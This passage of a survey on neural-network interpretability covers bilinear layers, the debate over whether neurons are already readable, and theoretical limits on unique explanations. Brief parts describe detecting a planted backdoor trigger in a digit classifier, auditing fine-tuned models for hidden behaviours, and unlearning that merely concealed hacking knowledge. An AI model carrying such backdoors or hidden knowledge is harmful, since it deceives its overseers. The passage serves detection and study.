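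*y* = λ₁(*u*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*u*₂ · *x*)² + …

Each term measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and the terms simply add up. Take *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues of ½ and −½, so the formula becomes

*y* = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

If only one input is 1, the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

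Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits, then calculated the eigenvectors for each digit without using any pictures. The most important eigenvectors, drawn as images, showed recognisable strokes. For the digit 5, two matched the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important ones were also similar in networks trained from different starting points. The images were clear only when the researchers had added noise to the training pictures. Without noise, the eigenvectors picked up stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting visible in the weights alone.

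They also found a circuit in a small language model with six bilinear MLP layers. One feature makes words such as "good" more likely after "not" if the earlier context suggested a word such as "bad". Neither the negation nor the negative context has much effect alone. The feature behaves much like the product *x*₁*x*₂, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, and they needed sparse autoencoders to find the features it connects. Reading a bilinear layer inside a deep model therefore still depends on a good dictionary of features.

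Bilinear layers reduce training efficiency far less than sparse weights do. In small language models, they needed about 6% more data to reach the same loss as SwiGLU, a type of layer common in current models, and did about equally well for the same training time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that deployed models still use other layers, so bilinear ones require training from scratch. However, Pearce and colleagues tried converting an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model by gradually removing the non-linearity from its SwiGLU layers. After brief further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy.

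### What happens when bilinear layers are stacked

One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs. A second layer multiplies those products in pairs, giving products of up to four inputs, and *L* layers give products of up to 2^*L* inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the output of one layer can contain about 525,000 different terms, and the output of three layers about 3 × 10¹⁹. The eigenvector formula works only for products of two inputs, so it doesn't apply to a multi-layer network as a whole.

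*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing out all these terms. Its method goes through the network one layer at a time, but ranks the directions in each layer by how much they matter to the whole network's function. The paper applies this method to a three-layer network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the network's dimensions did not reduce its accuracy. Analysing each layer separately missed most of these removable dimensions.

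The remaining network was readable largely because its early layers were close to linear. About 90% of the interaction strength in the first two layers involved the bias, which acts as an extra input of 1, and multiplying another input by 1 leaves it unchanged. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors almost directly back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. The products in the network were still essential, since a purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy on this task. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret fully, because they may contain complex interactions across several layers. Their networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

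The algebra of stacked bilinear layers allows exact comparisons that ordinary networks don't, even when nobody can read the layers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to attention and gives an efficient way to calculate, from the weights alone, how similar two networks' functions are. The similarity score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

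They used it to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever a picture contained a small black diamond. Comparisons on normal pictures did not reveal the change, but the new measure detected it and traced it to the digit 9. The method needs an earlier version of the network for comparison. The largest language model they tried had two attention layers.

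Other researchers have applied the same mathematics to models that don't use bilinear layers. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes an autoencoder that represents language-model activations with quadratic formulas instead of single directions. As with ordinary sparse autoencoders, the individual units differed between runs, but the region of activation space they covered was stable.

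### Starting from a known algorithm

When people already know a reasonable algorithm for a task, they can write it into the weights before training begins. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this for recognising textures such as fabric or stone. They started from the scattering transform, which applies filters for stripes of different widths and angles, takes the size of each response, and filters the results again. Averaging the responses over the picture then gives statistics that describe the texture.

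Their network computes this transform exactly before training. Training then adapts the weights, with a penalty on how far they move from their starting values. Without this limit, a network can keep the structure of an algorithm while its trained weights no longer have any relation to that algorithm. After training, the filters still looked like the original ones.

The approach did best when training data were very scarce, because the network started with a sensible method. On the data set that least resembled pure textures, a competing design overtook it as the data grew. The explanation is also only approximate once training has changed the weights. The bigger limitation is that the approach must start from a suitable algorithm, and nobody has one for writing an essay or holding a conversation.

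### Can readable models teach us about ordinary ones?

The main objection to this work is that companies will keep deploying cheaper, more capable models, and an explanation of a network trained to be readable may not apply to them. The objection is strongest for networks with sparse weights because they cost more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

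Gao and colleagues reply that transformers may learn the same basic circuit patterns, or motifs, at every scale. They propose building a series of readable models up to GPT-3's ability and using the motifs they find to guide the search in larger models. Their evidence so far is modest. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models do, and both kinds fail on long nested lists. But models can behave alike and still work differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. Gao and colleagues also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

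Readable models can also be used to test interpretability tools, because their parts are known, and this use doesn't depend on shared motifs. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer of their model and compared the results with the directions its neurons write. The transcoder's closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true directions, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's. This supports using transcoders over autoencoders to study what a layer computes, but neither recovered the true parts exactly, even though both were given the correct number of neurons and the correct number active at once.

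They then trained a smaller, dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

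## Were the neurons readable all along?

The dense layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained mixed many features in each neuron, but they had trained it to imitate a wider layer. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that ordinary networks mostly don't mix features this way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, argues that a network's own neurons are its readable units. If so, researchers can study the neurons directly, without first training a substitute such as a sparse autoencoder.

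The nearly 26,000-word essay spread far beyond the field. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". It also drew attention because Cammarata wrote it. He had helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, and he now thinks he misread that circuit.

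### A neuron for V shapes

Olah and colleagues had concluded that cats and the fronts of cars, which both activate neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, have nothing in common. The introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how to check this. If such a neuron detected a shared quality like sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. According to the article, researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron.

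Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese article about the essay, lists other things that activate it, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, and the spreading jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, reduce its activation. The V shape therefore passes the test that no shared quality could pass according to the older account.

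Cammarata thinks the earlier mistake came from the tools. Feature visualisation adds anything to an image that makes the neuron more active. InceptionV1's training pictures contain many cats and dogs, so the resulting images tended to include whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team restricted the procedure so that it followed the way real pictures activate the neuron. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most strongly, which gives a second clue to what it measures.

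The car circuit has a similar explanation. If the network had stored its car feature across dog neurons, later neurons would have to recover it from their combined pattern, but Cammarata reports that none does. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they looked like dog neurons because the training pictures contain far more dogs than cars. Cammarata also says he knows of no second published circuit of the kind the superposition account requires.

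This removes the hypothesis's first example but doesn't refute the hypothesis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Even if every neuron in a transformer responded to only one feature, the residual stream might still have to carry more features than it has dimensions, and those features would interfere with each other.

### The same network with newer parts

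When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that designers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. These changes made 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, and he calls the result the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

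The word "already" in the essay's title should therefore be read with care, because the original design's deep layers still come out messy when Cammarata retrains it. The readable network has a changed design, though designers adopted the changes to make networks learn better, not to make them readable. This makes the result more relevant to networks in use than the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which need far too much computation to deploy.

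Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons, each for a specific kind. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, we would instead expect the small versions to be the most tangled.

In a more extreme test, which Leiphone describes, he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One neuron detected curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected many kinds of circle.

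This is good evidence that a network with too few neurons can merge similar features instead of mixing unrelated ones. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the toy models of Elhage and colleagues predict superposition mainly for rare features, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. In the triangle example, sharing stopped being worthwhile once each feature was active about 46% of the time. A fairer test would limit the number of neurons in a layer whose features are rare, such as the names of particular people in a language model.

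### How unrelated things come to share a neuron

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing begins to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is hard to see from the trained neuron alone, but it makes sense if you follow how the neuron changed during training.

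This kind of explanation risks explaining too much. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron for rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. With links this loose, a person could connect almost any two objects in four or five steps. The idea is testable only if the steps occur in the predicted order during training, or if someone can predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears. Cammarata says he has followed neurons through training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of the original InceptionV1 design.

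Even if he is right, some of the practical difficulty with polysemantic neurons remains. A weight leading out of the "iy" neuron still carries both "diy" and "do it yourself" to whatever comes next, and the weight alone does not show which of them matters there. But the meanings would be related, so a person would have some hope of guessing them.

### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The audit counts "poles" instead of neurons. In most current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

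activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. With a gate value of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the up value is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate value of −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the activation stays close to zero for any moderate up value. The neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed direction and adds the result to the residual stream, so it has a positive pole, which adds that direction, and a negative pole, which subtracts it.

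Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Counting by pole is reasonable because later layers receive opposite signals from a neuron's positive and negative activations. But it also raises the share with one main job, since a neuron whose two poles have unrelated meanings counts as two clean poles.

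Three years earlier, the figures were much lower. Bricken and colleagues had people rate how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer model were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That project had a language model describe each neuron, then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron can serve a single function and still fail this test if the description is vague or wrong. So the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects better tools, newer models and a different question, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

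The 90% also depends on the audit's cutoff for weak activations. One neuron in Cammarata's notes responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the *Titanic*, 3 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. The neuron responds to one thing if we count only activations above half the maximum, but to three related things if we count everything above a tenth.

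Ranking activations by percentile gives another answer. Suppose we examine the top 0.1% of a million tokens, or 1,000 tokens, and only 200 concern the *Titanic*. The other 800 must concern something else, however weakly they activate the neuron. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron on its own natural range. Among strong activations in the sets he has examined more closely, he puts the share without arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, though these samples are small. He warns against treating any of these numbers as precise, and says he included one partly because early readers felt lost without it.

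### Can a description predict the neuron?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested more of this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. The five authors, including Cammarata, are all from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

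They began by removing weak activations. On every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, because the model can largely do without the others. It is less clear whether 2.9% is small, since a rise of less than half a percent undid about 18% of the training in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

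Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions a neuron has, judging this by its connections more than by the texts that activate it. For each strong activation, they traced a subcircuit, meaning the earlier neurons that caused it and the later parts of the network that used it. They then grouped each neuron's subcircuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

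Such a result favours neurons only if they do better than arbitrarily chosen units, so the study includes a set of random directions as a baseline. Neurons should also be compared with well-chosen directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations by neuron were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations by principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is old, so this may be another case of poor architecture making neurons look worse, but we still shouldn't assume that neurons are always the best units.

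The last tests concerned descriptions. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short account of each, and Tigges and colleagues checked whether the accounts could be used to do three things:

- **Detect.** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulate.** Where the neuron was strongly active, a model estimated its activation token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the real values undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
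- **Provoke.** A model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron activates on ten passages in every thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. It will correctly flag nine or ten passages and wrongly flag about 50. It is also easy to tell activating passages from random text. A description as broad as "the word *stop*" would score well on that test, even for the feature Gao and colleagues found that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".

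Simulation is a better test because the model runs on the estimated activations, so their values have to be right. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect estimate could undo 0.08 of that, the score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058. The remaining error may be tolerable for one neuron. Nobody knows what happens when thousands of simulated neurons take each other's outputs as inputs, but errors grow rapidly across layers in transcoder graphs, which is some reason for concern.

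### What a neuron adds to the stream

The inputs that activate a neuron can look unrelated even when the neuron's effect is simple. Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, therefore focused on the direction a neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to translate that direction into words and tested their readings by switching neurons off.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows the difference between what activates a neuron and how it affects the model's output. It is active in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a text about John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both, it makes the model more likely to output "John". In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research group, published automated descriptions of this model's neurons based on what activates them. Their description of this neuron does not mention "John".

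In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than "99% of neurons have one meaning". The "John" neuron, for example, counts as adding one concept even though two very different subjects activate it. The lens also misses some concepts, so it could miss a second contribution that no single word captures.

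Two further results answer older objections to studying neurons. Some researchers had found that a model seems to represent concepts differently from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Others had found that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still make sense of them.

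### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce had already built circuits from neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many sparse autoencoder units a circuit needs, and found that neurons did as well. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour on a simple task, and the researchers found it without using a second network.

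They also studied the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with transcoder features. Small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. The intermediate step is more credible because the two methods agree. The result also weakens one argument for learned dictionaries, that circuits built from neurons would be too large to read.

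Cammarata goes further and suspects that dictionaries can make a network harder to understand. In his vision experiments, according to Leiphone, features from sparse autoencoders responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons did. This result comes from one kind of image network, and it doesn't invalidate the unexpected findings that SAE or transcoder features have led to, such as the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

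### How many neurons does one token need?

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found how many neurons must stay active on a token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed for one token falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the other three families of ordinary dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to about 6.

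These counts matter more than the percentages for following a whole computation. If 3% of the largest Gemma model's neurons could not be described, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 of the neurons needed on each token would be unexplained. A person would still have to work out what the other 277,000 do together, even with a description of each one.

The study also questions the 7.8% figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared one that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may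 not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

### Which texts were the neurons tested on?

A description of a neuron is based on the texts its author looked at and may not fit others. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that explanations of neurons changed when the researchers used a different set of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the same criticism of Goodfire. People want interpretability largely to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where a theory that works on ordinary text may be of little use.

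The post lists texts that would make a harder test, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes the standard that we should learn more about what the model will do from the explanation than we could from reading the prompt.

In Goodfire's experiments, text written to match a neuron's description activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens, so the descriptions hold for some inputs beyond those the researchers had collected. But such text is an extreme example of what the neuron already responds to. It does not show whether the "John" neuron, for example, keeps its role during a jailbreak.

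### Labels and computations

The broadest objections concern how much labelled neurons explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

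Potts spoke before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, so the charge that it was a hunch has lost some of its force. The complaint that the underlying problems remain has not. Two networks can have exactly the same neurons, with the same correct descriptions, and compute different things. The exclusive-or network has these two:

*A* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂),  *B* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

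When the inputs are 0 or 1, *A* counts how many of them are on, and *B* is active only if both are. The function depends on how the output unit combines them:

| Output | Neither input on | One on | Both on | What the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* − 2*B* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Exactly one input is on |
| *A* − *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 | At least one input is on |
| *B* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both inputs are on |

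Someone with only the labels for *A* and *B* could not tell which of the three networks they were looking at, but here they could find out by reading the output weights. This is harder in a language model, because a neuron's effect passes through many more layers, and other neurons and attention heads can strengthen it, cancel it or make it irrelevant.

So Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't contradict each other, because Cammarata estimated what share of the parts a person can label, while Hilton was judging how much of what those parts compute together people understand. Hilton's exact figure means little, since there is no agreed unit for measuring this. His organisation, ARC, also sets a strict standard for understanding, by which even its 432-parameter network remains unexplained.

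There is fairly strong evidence that people and AI agents can describe most neurons in several open language models when those neurons are strongly active on ordinary text. Much of it comes from Goodfire, but Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result with a different method, and Transluce had found neurons usable before the essay. inneratom-ai has announced a study to check the 90% directly. Researchers have explained some of how neurons work together, with circuits for particular tasks and subcircuits for particular neurons, but they have nothing close to an account of a whole language model.

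Cammarata accepts much of this. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he said that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the good news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Neurons are also only part of a transformer. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, calls MLP layers fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and other tools for the residual stream.

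Descriptions of neurons can be useful before anyone understands the whole computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' directions to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods.

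Neurons stood out more as an aid to auditing. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and this could help an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in the model. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have only hidden the knowledge, not removed it.

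## Must a short and unique explanation exist?

Theoretical results show that two things researchers usually assume when they set out to explain a network are not guaranteed: that a readable explanation exists, and that other careful researchers would arrive at the same one. These results depend on assumptions, some of which don't hold for a person who can see the network's weights.

### Separating mixed signals

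Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the voices from the recordings alone. It looks for weighted sums of the recordings that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

This works as long as no more than one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If two sources each take all values between −1 and 1 equally often, plotting one against the other fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes its coordinates dependent, because when one is at its maximum, the other has to be 0. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, though these axes can be reordered, flipped or rescaled. Two equally strong Gaussian sources form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so we can't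 identify the original axes from the data.

When the mixing can be non-linear, the problem affects every distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 how to construct independent "sources" from any data. For example, we can replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and their weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new numbers are independent, because the weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. But we could also start with weight and then rank heights among people of the same weight, which gives a different pair of independent numbers. We can work out a person's height and weight exactly from either pair, so we can't learn from more data which pair, if either, reflects the real causes.

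Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to separate the factors behind unlabelled data, such as the shape, colour and position of objects in pictures. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets fit the data equally well but mix all the original factors together. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify, without labels, which ones had separated the factors well.

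### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Extra information about the sources can make the explanation unique. The two Gaussian voices in the earlier example formed a round cloud. If we know that only the first speaker became louder in the second minute, we can find the direction of the first voice, because the points from that minute form an ellipse that is longest in that direction.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) extends this idea to non-linear mixing. The method pairs each data point with an auxiliary variable, such as the minute of the recording, and trains a classifier to distinguish these real pairs from pairs in which the variable's value is chosen at random. Under the theorem's conditions, the classifier's hidden units recover the sources, except that each may be stretched or squeezed. The auxiliary variable must affect the sources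 strongly and in sufficiently different ways. For example, if both speakers had become louder by the same amount, the cloud would have grown but stayed round.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives other conditions, including sparse connections between the sources and the data, that make the sources recoverable without an auxiliary variable. But a guarantee of uniqueness may have limited practical use. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the main results with auxiliary variables assume unlimited data, so they don't show how much data is enough.

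### What changes when the weights are visible

The unmixing theorems don't imply that a trained network's computation is unknowable. They concern ICA, where both the sources and the function that mixed them are unknown, whereas a trained network's function is known.

The theorems are more relevant to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn from activations without using the weights. SAEs rely on sparsity to single out one dictionary, but the dictionaries differ between training runs, which suggests that sparsity isn't always enough in practice. The theorems also apply to anyone who hopes that a network's features match the true causes behind its training data.

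Even when we know exactly what function a network computes, we can describe it in different ways. A stack of linear layers is the extreme case, since infinitely many sets of hidden units compute the same function. ReLUs remove most of this freedom, because rotating a layer's values before a ReLU generally changes the result, but they don't determine what the neurons mean.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

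In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. An explanation had to specify the circuit where the computation happens and the logic gates it consists of, such as AND and OR, matched to neurons.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a gate. For example, the neuron *A* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) from the smaller exclusive-or network has the value 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. *A* is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The AND reading fails because the network's other neuron is also an AND gate. Both gates would be false whether no input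 or one input was on, but the right answer is false in the first case and true in the second. The researchers kept only readings that pass this kind of check, which left about 536 for each circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, as in causal abstraction. They started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that match its variables when values are swapped between inputs. They listed 56 formulas for exclusive-or and tried two. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

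Some of this abundance comes from spare neurons combined with a lenient test. Suppose the smaller network has two identical copies of *A* and computes

*y* = ½*A* + ½*A*′ − 2*B*,  with *B* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

and that any output above ¼ counts as "yes". If we delete one copy of *A*, the output with one input on falls from 1 to ½, which is still "yes", and the other answers also stay the same. There are therefore three perfect circuits, one with each copy and one with both. A stricter test, which compared the output values instead of the answers, would accept only the circuit with both.

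As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits. The number fell when they trained a network to compute more logic gates at once, up to four. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use their neurons for many tasks. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

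They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Two accounts of a network could coexist in the same way if all their predictions matched, including those about the effects of ablations. If their predictions differ for some untested intervention, researchers can carry it out and rule out at least one of them. A few more experiments of this kind might rule out many of the 45,543 explanations.

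### Matching any algorithm to any network

A variable in an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. To test for this, researchers describe a layer's activations in new coordinates, using a function called an alignment map. They swap one of the new coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. The map is usually linear, often a rotation.

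*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under a few assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. No two inputs may produce the same activations in a layer, every possible output must be reachable from some activation in each layer, and the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers.

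The proof works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. The earlier hypothesis, for example, was that a network adds three numbers by starting with the first two. Since every input has its own activations, an unrestricted map can assign a partial sum of 3 to the activations for the input 1, 2, 3. If we replace this with the partial sum of 9 from the input 4, 5, 6, the map can convert the change into any activations that make the network output 12. The hypothesis passes the test even if the network never adds the first two numbers.

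In experiments on the indirect-object task, a flexible map also matched a simple algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map failed on names that were not in its training data, so testing on new names would have shown that the match was spurious. Linear maps did much worse on untrained models and improved roughly as the models learned the task.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust very flexible maps, but not to dismiss every causal abstraction result. Restricting the map to linear functions is still an assumption about how networks represent things, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of this assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats their theorem as a stronger form of an old philosophical argument that, with enough freedom of interpretation,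 almost any physical system can count as running any program.

### False links from linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can also mislead. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first, *g*, is −1 in a sentence about a man and 1 in a sentence about a woman. The model uses only the second, *n*, to choose the verb, and chooses a plural one when *n* is positive. In both sentences *n* is −1, because "man" and "woman" are singular.

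We can also describe the activation with the coordinates *g* and *v* = 2*g* − *n*, which is a reversible linear change. In the sentence about the man, *g* and *v* are both −1. If we give *g* the value from the sentence about the woman and keep *v* fixed, then *n* = 2*g* − *v* becomes 3, and the model switches to a plural verb. Our choice of coordinates is the only reason gender appears to control whether the verb is plural.

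The researchers found this false link in a real language model, and a less obvious one in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A person who adds 27 and 64 carries a 1 to the tens. With a linear map, the researchers could swap in a "no carry" value from 18 + 11, which should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps were highly effective. But deleting the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them for addition.

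Further tests can detect such cases. For a real feature, such as the link between a singular subject and a singular verb, unaltered sentences already lay in the regions of activation space that produced the right verbs. For the false links, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Agreement under swaps is therefore necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient.

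### The shortest complete description

A network might have many valid explanations and still have none that is short. Minimum description length, a principle from statistics, gives a way to measure this. It looks for the description of some data with the smallest total length in bits:

*L*(data) = *L*(model) + *L*(data given the model)

The second term is the amount of information needed to correct the model's errors. Gauderis and colleagues apply the formula to interpretability by treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections.

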